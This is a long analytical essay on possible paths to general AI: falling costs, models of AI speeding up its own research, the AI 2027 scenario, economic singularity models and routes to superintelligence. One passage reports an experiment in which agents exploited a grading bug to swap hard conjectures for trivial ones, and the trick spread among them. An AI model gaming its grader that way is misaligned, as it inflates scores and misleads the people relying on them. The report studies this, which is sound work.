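If costs fall at either of the two faster rates, the expensive path lasts two or three years, so the world would be on it in 2040 only if general ability arrived in about 2037 or later. At the slower rates, general ability could arrive around 2030 and still cost more than employing people in 2040. Zhu warns against using his rate as a forecast, because half of the fall happened in two months and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The bottom row would apply if general ability needed very large models that developers could not make smaller or more efficient.

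One reply to the objection is that users always move on to harder tasks. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running an agent-based process could cost more than five times as much by 2028, despite more efficient models. Companies may well spend more on AI every year, but general ability is a fixed level, so its price can still fall while the newest systems go on to do things no person can.

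Demand for chips to run harder tasks could still keep general ability expensive. If laboratories pay a great deal to run superhuman systems, everyone else has to pay more for computing too. So far this effect has been too weak to offset falling costs. If chip rents kept rising by about 30 percent a year, as in 2026, and the cost of a given ability otherwise fell fivefold a year, the net fall would still be nearly fourfold a year. The hundredfold gap would then close in 3.4 years instead of 2.9. Rents would have to rise fivefold a year to cancel the fall.

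A lack of competition might have a larger effect. Pplware reports that Emberson and Roodman suggest costs fall fastest at first because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra only until rivals catch up. They did not test this explanation. If only one company or state had general ability, it could keep charging extra for years, even if the system cost little to run.

The evidence better supports the expensive path as a transition than as a lasting state. For it to last a decade, the methods that usually cut costs would have to stop working once AI reached general ability, chips would have to become much scarcer than they are now, or one supplier would have to keep rivals out of the market. Any of these could happen, but past cost trends don't imply that any of them will.

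### Who would get access

Buyers would use an expensive general system where a good answer is worth far more than the time it takes a person to find it. If it cost $600 to do what a person does in an hour, a company might use it to look for faults in a chip design before production starts, but not to answer letters. The best-paid specialists would face competition first, since that price undercuts a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour but not a bookkeeper who earns $40. Most other workers would keep their jobs, and the taxes on their wages would still fund pensions.

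Most people would use cheaper, less capable models, and a milder version of this split already exists. Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, ten times the rate of the weaker Haiku 4.5, according to *Commodifying thinking*. The weaker models also get cheaper faster. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80 percent and its mid-tier model by 20 percent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which uses a longer set of price records, finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

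Large firms would also get more from the same subscription. *Why the Cost of AI Keeps Magically Going Down?* (Romero, 2025) mentions a leaked OpenAI plan for products costing up to $20,000 a month. At the top price, a small firm that used the product for 160 hours a month would pay $125 an hour, while a large firm that ran it continuously would pay about $27.

Under rationing, governments would compete with companies for the same chips. States with data centres on their territory could reserve some of the capacity for hospitals or defence, while other states would depend on foreign suppliers, which might serve their own governments first in a crisis. Falling costs might not solve this. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that cheaper AI does not guarantee lower prices for users or wider access, and that what a country gains also depends on its institutions,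 infrastructure and skills.

A drug company could afford to use a general system to study a promising molecule, but most universities could not. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models may become concentrated among users with large budgets. High costs already affect independent testing, since running a single programming benchmark on some models costs thousands of dollars. If academic groups could no longer afford such tests, governments would have to rely more on what AI companies report about their own systems.

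AI companies would probably be among the first users, because they already control the chips and pay some of the highest salaries. A system that is far too expensive for an accounting firm may be worth the cost to its developer if it finds a way to halve the cost of the next system. The developer then has a reason to use more of its chips for research instead of serving customers, which at first makes the shortage worse for everyone else. If each cheaper system takes less time to find the next saving, the expensive path leads to explosive development.

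## The explosive path: AI that speeds up its own development

On the explosive path, AI systems do AI research, and their results speed up later research. The systems propose and test changes to how developers build and train models. When a change works, a model of a given ability needs less computing power. The same chips can then run more AI systems as researchers, or better ones, so the next improvement comes sooner.

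The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines cleverer than people would design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress could slow even if AI took over all AI research, because the easy improvements could run out or some other input to research could stay scarce.

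People often call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. According to a note from METR (2026), some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without people. Cunningham and colleagues ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stay the same.

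### Feedback through software, chip design and chip production

Feedback through software is the fastest, because a better training method works on chips already in place. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this feedback could be enough for explosive development without new hardware. They count nearly everything except chips as software, including a model's design, its training data and its scaffold. The main delays come from running experiments and training the next model, which can take months.

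AI can also design better chips, but manufacturing and installing them takes a year or more, even if the design took a day. A better design also helps only with new chips, while a software improvement applies to every chip a company owns.

Feedback through chip production is slower still. Developers use revenue from AI to buy more chips, and manufacturers eventually build more factories. Data centres take years to build, and chip factories usually take longer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this feedback already exists inside single companies, which spend their AI revenue on more computing.

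Some models of an explosion, such as the one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), include only the software feedback loop. Davidson's earlier work also includes hardware research and rising investment. In reality, hardware would keep improving too, so an explosion could happen even if software feedback alone were slightly too weak to cause one.

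### The simplest model

Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how many AI researchers of a fixed quality the existing chips can run. Let *Q* be all the research effort so far. If AI does all the research, the simplest model has two equations:

A = Q^r

dQ/dt = A

In the first equation, *r* is the returns to research, or how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second equation makes the effort in each month proportional to the number of AI researchers. Differentiating the first equation gives dA/dt = r × Q^(r−1) × dQ/dt. Since Q = A^(1/r) and dQ/dt = A, dividing both sides by *A* gives

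growth rate of A = r × A^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). If *r* is 1, the growth rate stays constant and software improves exponentially. The growth rate rises with each doubling if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.2. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4 / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 37 months. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, and progress gradually slows.

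| Returns to research | Software gain after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6-fold | 21-fold | 53-fold |
| 1.0 | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 1.2 | 11-fold | 590-fold | 29 billion-fold |

After a year, the three cases are still close together. Estimates of algorithmic progress already differ by much more than the cases do, so one very fast year would not show which case the world was in. Even the slowing loop in the top row makes software 53 times as efficient in three years, which would be hard for any government to keep up with.

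The figure of 29 billion is unrealistic because software cannot improve without limit. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, though nobody knows at what point the slowdown would begin. The model also leaves out delays. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, observe that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some ideas build on the results of others.

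The model also ignores how clever researchers are and counts only their number. This could skew its results in either direction, because even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would contribute very little, while a few much better researchers might contribute a lot. Ho and Whitfill find almost no data on how intelligence translates into research output.

### Estimates of the returns to research

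Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both have tripled every year, *r* is 1.

Eth and Davidson look at several fields of AI and computer science. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that running the best algorithms of 2017 took an eighteenth of the computing that the best of 2012 took for the same results, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Measuring effort by the number of researchers, Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1.

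Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, got similar results when they measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all above 1, but the uncertainty is so large that values below 1 are quite possible. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI, whose spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while language models' training efficiency improved about threefold. With computing making up two thirds of research costs, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96.

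Neither measure of effort is good. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that inspired the "residual connections" used in language models. OpenAI's payroll leaves out the academics whose results the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the growth in effort and raise *r*. The estimates for software are no better, since they are average growth rates over several years. The historical data are not good enough to show whether *r* is 1.2 or 0.8, and those values lead to completely different futures.

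### Whether research needs more hardware

These estimates of *r* come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow enormously while the chips available for testing their ideas stayed roughly the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest.

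Ho and Whitfill show how much a shortage of chips could matter. If more researchers can partly make up for the shortage, and computing accounts for two thirds of research costs, research effort grows only with the cube root of the number of researchers. The second equation of the model becomes dQ/dt = A^(1/3), and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 3. None of their estimates is that high. With an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling of four months, each doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the last, and software would improve 22-fold in three years. If researchers cannot substitute for experiments at all, adding AI researchers eventually makes no difference, whatever *r* is.

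Eth and Davidson accept that limited computing power would slow the loop, but they think AI researchers could find ways around it. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them each month. This works well if small experiments reliably show how large models will behave. If researchers have to test an idea at close to the size of the newest model, the experiment uses most of the chips however efficient the software is.

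The same problem arises with the improvements themselves, because some methods bring large gains only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where *T* is training compute. Better algorithms raise *A*, so if *T* stops growing, they help only until *A* reaches *T*. But Cunningham and colleagues also note that developers may have found methods suited to ever larger runs because they knew their runs would keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for methods that suit it, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

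Experiments could settle part of this dispute, which is unusual among arguments about AGI. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu had earlier tried to get the answer from past prices, but the results were inconclusive. The experiment would be expensive, and only companies that can afford to train the largest models could run it at that scale.

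### Whether the present loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Whitfill and seven co-authors ask what happens when AI improves slightly, by one point on Epoch AI's index of general capability. They don't assume that AI has taken over all research. The better model makes research more productive, which leads to more efficient algorithms, which raise the index again. The acceleration sustains itself if the first point leads to at least one more.

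They multiply three numbers to find out. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. They don't know the third number, which is how much an extra point on the index increases research effort. The increase would have to be about 15 percent (1 / 6.5) for the product to reach 1.

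A rough calculation suggests that each point of progress leads to less than one further point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Staff at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. On these figures, each point leads to about 0.56 further points, those lead to about 0.32, and so on, so a one-point gain from outside the feedback loop eventually grows to about 2.3 points. The feedback is considerable, but it fades unless people keep adding chips and researchers.

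The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is too high. It also applies only to people's work, which is just part of what research needs. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9 percent.

But the 9 percent gain per point is an average since early 2025, and the gain has probably been rising. If the most recent doubling of productivity took fewer than about five points, the loop would already be at the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. One guess from Epoch is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so a 9 percent gain would be enough to reach it.

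Feedback through revenue, chips and data could also bring the total to 1. The loops add together in the full version of the model, so these would have to contribute 0.44 between them. There is little direct evidence of how much they contribute. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that today's loop would fade, and it provides no evidence about the loop in 2030.

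Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cut that process's computing to almost nothing, the total would fall by almost half, and progress would stop until something improved the other process. Some gains also have a low limit. If a program uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. If the comparison holds, the first months of automated research would be a poor guide to later years.

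The acceleration might also be limited to a few kinds of work. AI could become extremely good at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose results a computer can check, while barely improving at work with unclear goals. That may be enough for AI to keep speeding up its own development, if better algorithms mostly require checkable tasks. Development would then be explosive in a few laboratories and close to the limited path everywhere else.

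### What measurements from 2026 show

Public tests can measure how well AI performs set research tasks. On CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent 15 months later. But Anthropic notes that such tests cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and only the AI companies have that information.

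To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic compared its choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did so about half the time. The test covered only single decisions, and research also requires judgement over months, such as recognising that a whole project was a mistake.

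Other figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect are harder to interpret. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff report. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but this figure measures use, not results. Research as a whole also speeds up by less than the parts that AI takes over. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly or speed up the rest as well.

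The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic could let AI do more of the reviewing, but people would know less about what was in its systems.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still decide what to work on, and the claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. A chart from its report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the cost of the median researcher's coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. At $150 an hour, that would pay for four hours of a person's work. The researchers evidently find the agents useful, but the chart records only what OpenAI spent. Willison's best guess is that the steep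 rise at the end came when staff got access to a new model.

METR has a test that outsiders can follow, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants have made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each 1 percent gain in speed took people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 to spend on improving a recent record, and they made only small contributions. That record was already highly optimised, so the easy gains had already been made.

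The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic places itself on a middle course, toward a future in which AI lets a company of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more but people still choose the direction. The measurements fit that description better than they fit a self-sustaining loop, but they would look much the same in the last year before such a loop began.

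AI companies have better data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability. They warn that no company wants to be the first to share such figures, because competitors and regulators would also see them, and suggest that the industry agree on common measures.

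### *AI 2027* as a worked storyline

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the loop month by month at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. They measure the loop's strength with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments, so it is much harder to raise than a single engineer's productivity. The fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff is therefore not the same as a multiplier of 4.

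| Date in the story | What AI does at OpenBrain | Multiplier | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with programming | 1.5 | Faster programming speeds up research as a whole |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 | Skills from training tasks carry over to real research |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 takes over all programming | 4 | AI handles ever longer tasks, and the agents find major new methods for memory and learning |
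| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 | AI can learn research judgement, though no program can grade it |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 | Better choices of experiment make up for scarce chips |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Not stated | Skill at AI research extends to every other field |

In the story, a shortage of chips limits how much AI can speed up its own development. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do as much work as 50,000 of the world's best programmers would at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI. By June it is 10 times as fast, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast, because about half of it comes from growth in computing power, which AI has not sped up.

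Kokotajlo and colleagues date each later stage by estimating how long people alone would need to reach it, then dividing that time by the speedup they expect from AI. An error in either estimate therefore shifts the date of every stage that follows. They think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. In a later note, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median dates were somewhat later.

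Most of the speedup comes after March, when AI has already taken over the programming and begins to acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good questions and experiments. In January, Agent-2's research taste is at about the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. By September, Agent-4's is better than anyone's. This rapid improvement is the weakest step in the scenario. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, which found weaknesses in both taste and execution in four attempts at autonomous research. If research taste took five years to train instead of six months, OpenBrain would spend those years with excellent AI programmers and a multiplier not far above 4.

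The multiplier describes how fast researchers use up the available improvements, but not how many there are. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a multiplier of 100 might halve the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every few days. They expect perhaps five to ten such halvings before progress levels off, which would make training 32 to about 1,000 times cheaper. Such an explosion could be over within months. Another would depend on AI finding a new approach with room for further gains.

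Much of this happens out of public view. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 for its own research, and the public gets only a smaller version of Agent-3 in July 2027, when the multiplier has already reached 10. The company has promised to let Britain's AI safety institute test its models before deployment, but it counts only releases to outside customers as deployment, so the institute never sees the models kept for internal research. A law that requires testing before release would not cover those models either.

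Rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute would also fail to cover a software explosion, since the models improve without using more compute. Eth and Davidson recommend that governments follow the companies' research and test the most powerful systems the companies use internally. Such oversight would have to exist before the loop starts. In the simple model with an *r* of 1.2, the whole process takes about three years, so it could begin as late as 2036 and still finish by 2040.

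## What a singularity would be and what economic models say

In the simple model of AI that improves its own software, infinitely many doublings occur within about three years if the returns to research are 1.2. Mathematicians call a point at which a quantity becomes infinite a singularity. People who write about AI have borrowed the word but often mean something else by it.

### From von Neumann to Chalmers

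The term "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that the two had talked about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The economist William Nordhaus quotes this recollection in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017). In 1965, I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, the intelligence explosion, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

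Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay, using it for the point at which people have to discard their old models of the world. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computing and predicted a singularity in 2045. He expected extreme growth rates but not infinite ones.

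The philosopher David Chalmers made the idea an explicit argument in 2010. He argued that, unless something prevents it, people will build AI as capable as themselves, which will build something more capable, and so on until AI is far beyond them. One crucial premise is that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is close to assuming that the returns to research stay at 1 or above, and Chalmers had no data to settle it either.

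These authors make three different claims: that growth becomes infinite at a finite date, that growth becomes far faster than ever before, and that nobody can predict what happens after some point. Any of them can be true without the others. An economy that grows 30 percent a year becomes 39 times as large in 14 years, which is very fast but easy to calculate. A war can make the next decade unpredictable while growth stays at 2 percent. Genewein and colleagues note that people now commonly use "singularity" for any rapid take-off, even if nothing becomes infinite.

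### Growth that reaches infinity

Under exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size:

dx/dt = kx, so x = x₀ × e^(kt)

The growth rate *k* never changes and every doubling takes equally long. However large *x* gets, it is finite on every date. Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises in proportion to *x*:

dx/dt = kx²

Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and therefore

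x = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), when *x* becomes infinite. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. If an economy starts out growing at 2 percent a year, k·x₀ is 0.02 and *x* becomes infinite after 50 years.

| Year | Exponential growth: size | Hyperbolic growth: size | Hyperbolic growth: rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 percent |
| 14 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 2.8 percent |
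| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4 percent |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 percent |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100 percent |
| 50 | 2.7 | Infinite | Infinite |

If both curves started in 2026, nobody could use ordinary economic statistics to tell them apart in 2040. This matters for claims that the singularity has already failed to arrive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* quotes a promise that the debts people were then worried about would look like a molehill by 2040, and asks whether any of this feels true now that more than half the time from 2005 to 2040 has passed. It doesn't, but it wouldn't at the halfway point even if growth were following a hyperbolic curve.

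Any exponent above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, though the wait can be very long. If the exponent is 1 + *e*, the date is 1/(*e* × the starting annual growth rate) years away. With an exponent of 1.1 and a starting rate of 2 percent, the wait is 500 years. With the exponent of 2 used in the table, an economy would have to be growing by about 7 percent a year in 2026 to reach infinity in 2040.

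No real economy could follow the curve to its end. In year 49 the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and the tenth less than a day. Long before then, a doubling would take less time than pouring the foundations of a factory. Any input that could not double that quickly would start to limit growth, and the growth rate would fall. The mathematics therefore helps with the narrow question of whether growth keeps speeding up until it meets such a limit, but is of little use for predicting where growth ends up.

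### Tasks that hold back the rest

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the continuation of automation by looms, engines and computers. They begin with a model by Joseph Zeira in which machines do a share *α* of all tasks. If technology improves at rate *g*, output per person grows in the long run at

g / (1 − α)

If *g* is 1.3 percent, growth is about 2 percent a year when machines account for a third of the work and 13 percent when they account for nine tenths. Growth rises without limit as the machines' share, *α*, approaches 1.

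History does not fit this formula, because machines have been taking over tasks for 200 years, yet growth and capital's share of income were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore change one assumption and treat tasks as complements, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. Automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the tasks that still need people take up more of the economy. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income after almost all tasks have been automated.

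A small calculation shows how strong this brake is. Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks, people do all of them, and the tasks can only weakly replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If machines then take over nine of the tasks and become available without limit, output rises tenfold because everybody now works on the tenth task, and tenfold again because the abundance of the other nine can partly make up for the scarcity of the tenth. Output can therefore rise at most a hundredfold, however many machines are added.

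So a single remaining human task rules out infinite growth, at least until people get better at that task. But output could still rise 100-fold, and doing so in 14 years would mean growth of 39 percent a year. Such bottlenecks are therefore a good argument against a strict singularity, but a much weaker one against unprecedented growth.

The same reasoning applies to research, where people or scarce chips can hold back the automated steps. Jones, one of the three, writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that growth could well accelerate but that such "weak links" will probably slow the acceleration. He notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

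### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looks for signs of a singularity in economic data. In his model, computing improves at a constant rate, without automated research. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. If it replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), firms spend a growing share of their budgets on the input that improves fastest, and growth speeds up. If it does not, even very fast improvements in computing eventually stop adding to growth.

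He simulates an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, though *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation never changes. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but wages still grow by 200 percent a year in year 80 because total income grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks.

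Nordhaus then checks American data, mostly up to 2014, for six signs that production is moving this way.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
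| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, though the share of computers had fallen recently | Positive |
| Statistics hide a boom in productivity | No broad speed-up in industries that use information technology | Negative |

He defines the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which his simulation reaches when capital takes about 80 percent of income. If capital's share keeps rising at the rate measured since 2000, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive sign implies a date more than a century away.

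Nordhaus's dates are less reliable than his results. He extrapolates in a straight line, although the process accelerates in his own model. More importantly, the first test measures how easily capital replaced labour in the past, and AGI would replace labour in ways no earlier machine could. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before employers had access to any of today's systems. The productivity test is the soundest of the six, because an explosion cannot happen without a positive result. But a negative result is consistent with both no acceleration and year 14 in the table of growth curves.

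### Whether human tasks run out

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the effects of AGI, which Nordhaus's data could not contain. They define AGI more broadly than usual, as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into tiny tasks, rank these by the computing power a machine needs for them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises steadily. If some human tasks are always too complex for machines, people never run out of work. But the brain does a finite amount of computing, so there may be a most complex human task, and machines that got past it could do all human work.

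| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fall by 1 percent a year, never to zero | Grows about 2 percent a year | Rise with output |
| Bout of automation | Fall sharply, then slowly, never to zero | No single rate | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Growth reaches 18 percent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
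| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |

Wages collapse because an employer who can use a machine for any task will not pay a person more than the machine costs. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, wages end at a little over a third of their starting level. The collapse comes before machines can do everything, because the people they displace crowd into the remaining tasks until some have to compete with machines again. At the model's starting stock of capital, this happens when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks. It happens later if investors build up more capital in the meantime, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In the baseline scenario, labour's share of income starts to fall rapidly after about year 14, which would be 2040 if the scenario had begun in 2026.

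The 18 percent is exponential growth, so this scenario contains no singularity in the strict sense. It also depends heavily on one assumption. Once people are no longer needed, machines produce more machines, and the long-run growth rate is

(yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) / 2

Impatience is the rate at which savers discount the future, and the 2 reflects their reluctance to postpone consumption. With values of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.04, growth is 18 percent. If a unit of machinery produced only 0.25 a year instead of 0.50, growth would be 5.5 percent. Full automation could therefore bring anything from growth like that of fast-growing Asian economies to unprecedented growth, depending on how quickly machines can reproduce their own value.

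In Korinek and Suh's model, output becomes infinite in finite time when machines also do research. This happens once the automated share of research exceeds the share of production that people still do, multiplied by a factor for how hard new ideas are to find. If people still do a tenth of production and that factor is 3, automating more than 30 percent of research would be enough. For this result, Korinek and Suh made tasks easier to substitute for one another, which removes the bottlenecks that Aghion and colleagues describe.

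They also try the opposite change, adding an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. If its owners receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and the economy eventually stagnates. They expect that in reality automated research will bring rapid progress and fixed resources will then limit it, but they have no model that combines the two. Depending on the assumptions, the same framework produces growth rates of 2 percent, 18 percent, infinity or eventually zero. It is useful for finding the assumptions that matter, but it gives no reason to think that any of these outcomes is likely.

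### Routes from AGI to superintelligence

Economists mostly take the progress of AI as given. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues instead ask how AI might get from human level to superintelligence. They count a system as AGI if it roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would have to outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

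| Route | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models with more data and computing | Good data, money, energy or chips run short; neural networks of the present kind may not be enough |
| New methods | A design that learns continually or needs far less data | Nobody can forecast breakthroughs, and ideas get harder to find |
| Groups of AI systems | Many human-level systems divide up the work, as a company does | Copies of one model may add little to each other; errors can spread through the group |
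| Self-improvement | AI does the research that produces better AI | Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably; experiments take time |

The routes can operate together, and several obstacles affect more than one route. Genewein and colleagues regard the strength of each obstacle as an open research question.

They are not very worried that ideas are getting harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. This comparison leaves out the laboratories those researchers would need.

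Unreliable grading is a more serious problem. In one experiment, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. A self-improvement loop with such a fault would raise the AI's scores without improving the AI.

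Another obstacle, called the abstraction barrier, is that present models learn from concepts people have already formed. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, however many texts it was given. If AI cannot form new concepts from raw observation, a single system may stay near human level, and only large groups of systems could go further.

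The route through groups is therefore the least demanding, because it needs no scientific breakthrough after AGI, only many copies and a good way to organise them. The copies must be cheap, so on the expensive path this route would be unavailable until costs fell.

### Physics, experiments and factories

Computing is still far from the limits set by physical law. Takahashi puts the energy a modern transistor uses to switch at about 10^-17 joules, some 3,500 times the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. If engineers halved that energy every two years, reaching the minimum would take more than 23 years, and computers that erase no information could in principle go below it. Nordhaus reports that the energy needed per calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. The speed of light is a firmer limit. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach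 the other side of the Earth, so a system spread across the planet cannot react as a whole any faster.

Time would limit progress sooner than energy would. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer. Simulation can replace some experiments, but Takahashi points out that it usually runs slower than reality when the aim is to discover new properties of matter, because it has to calculate at a finer level than the thing it studies. New kinds of chips depend on such discoveries. AI could still save time by choosing better experiments and running many at once.

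Building things also takes time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world had a million capable general-purpose robots in 2033, and that robots and automated factories then made more of both. The world's workforce, by comparison, is about 3.5 billion people.

| Time for the number of robots to double | Robots in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Two years | 11 million |
| One year | 128 million |
| Six months | 16 billion |

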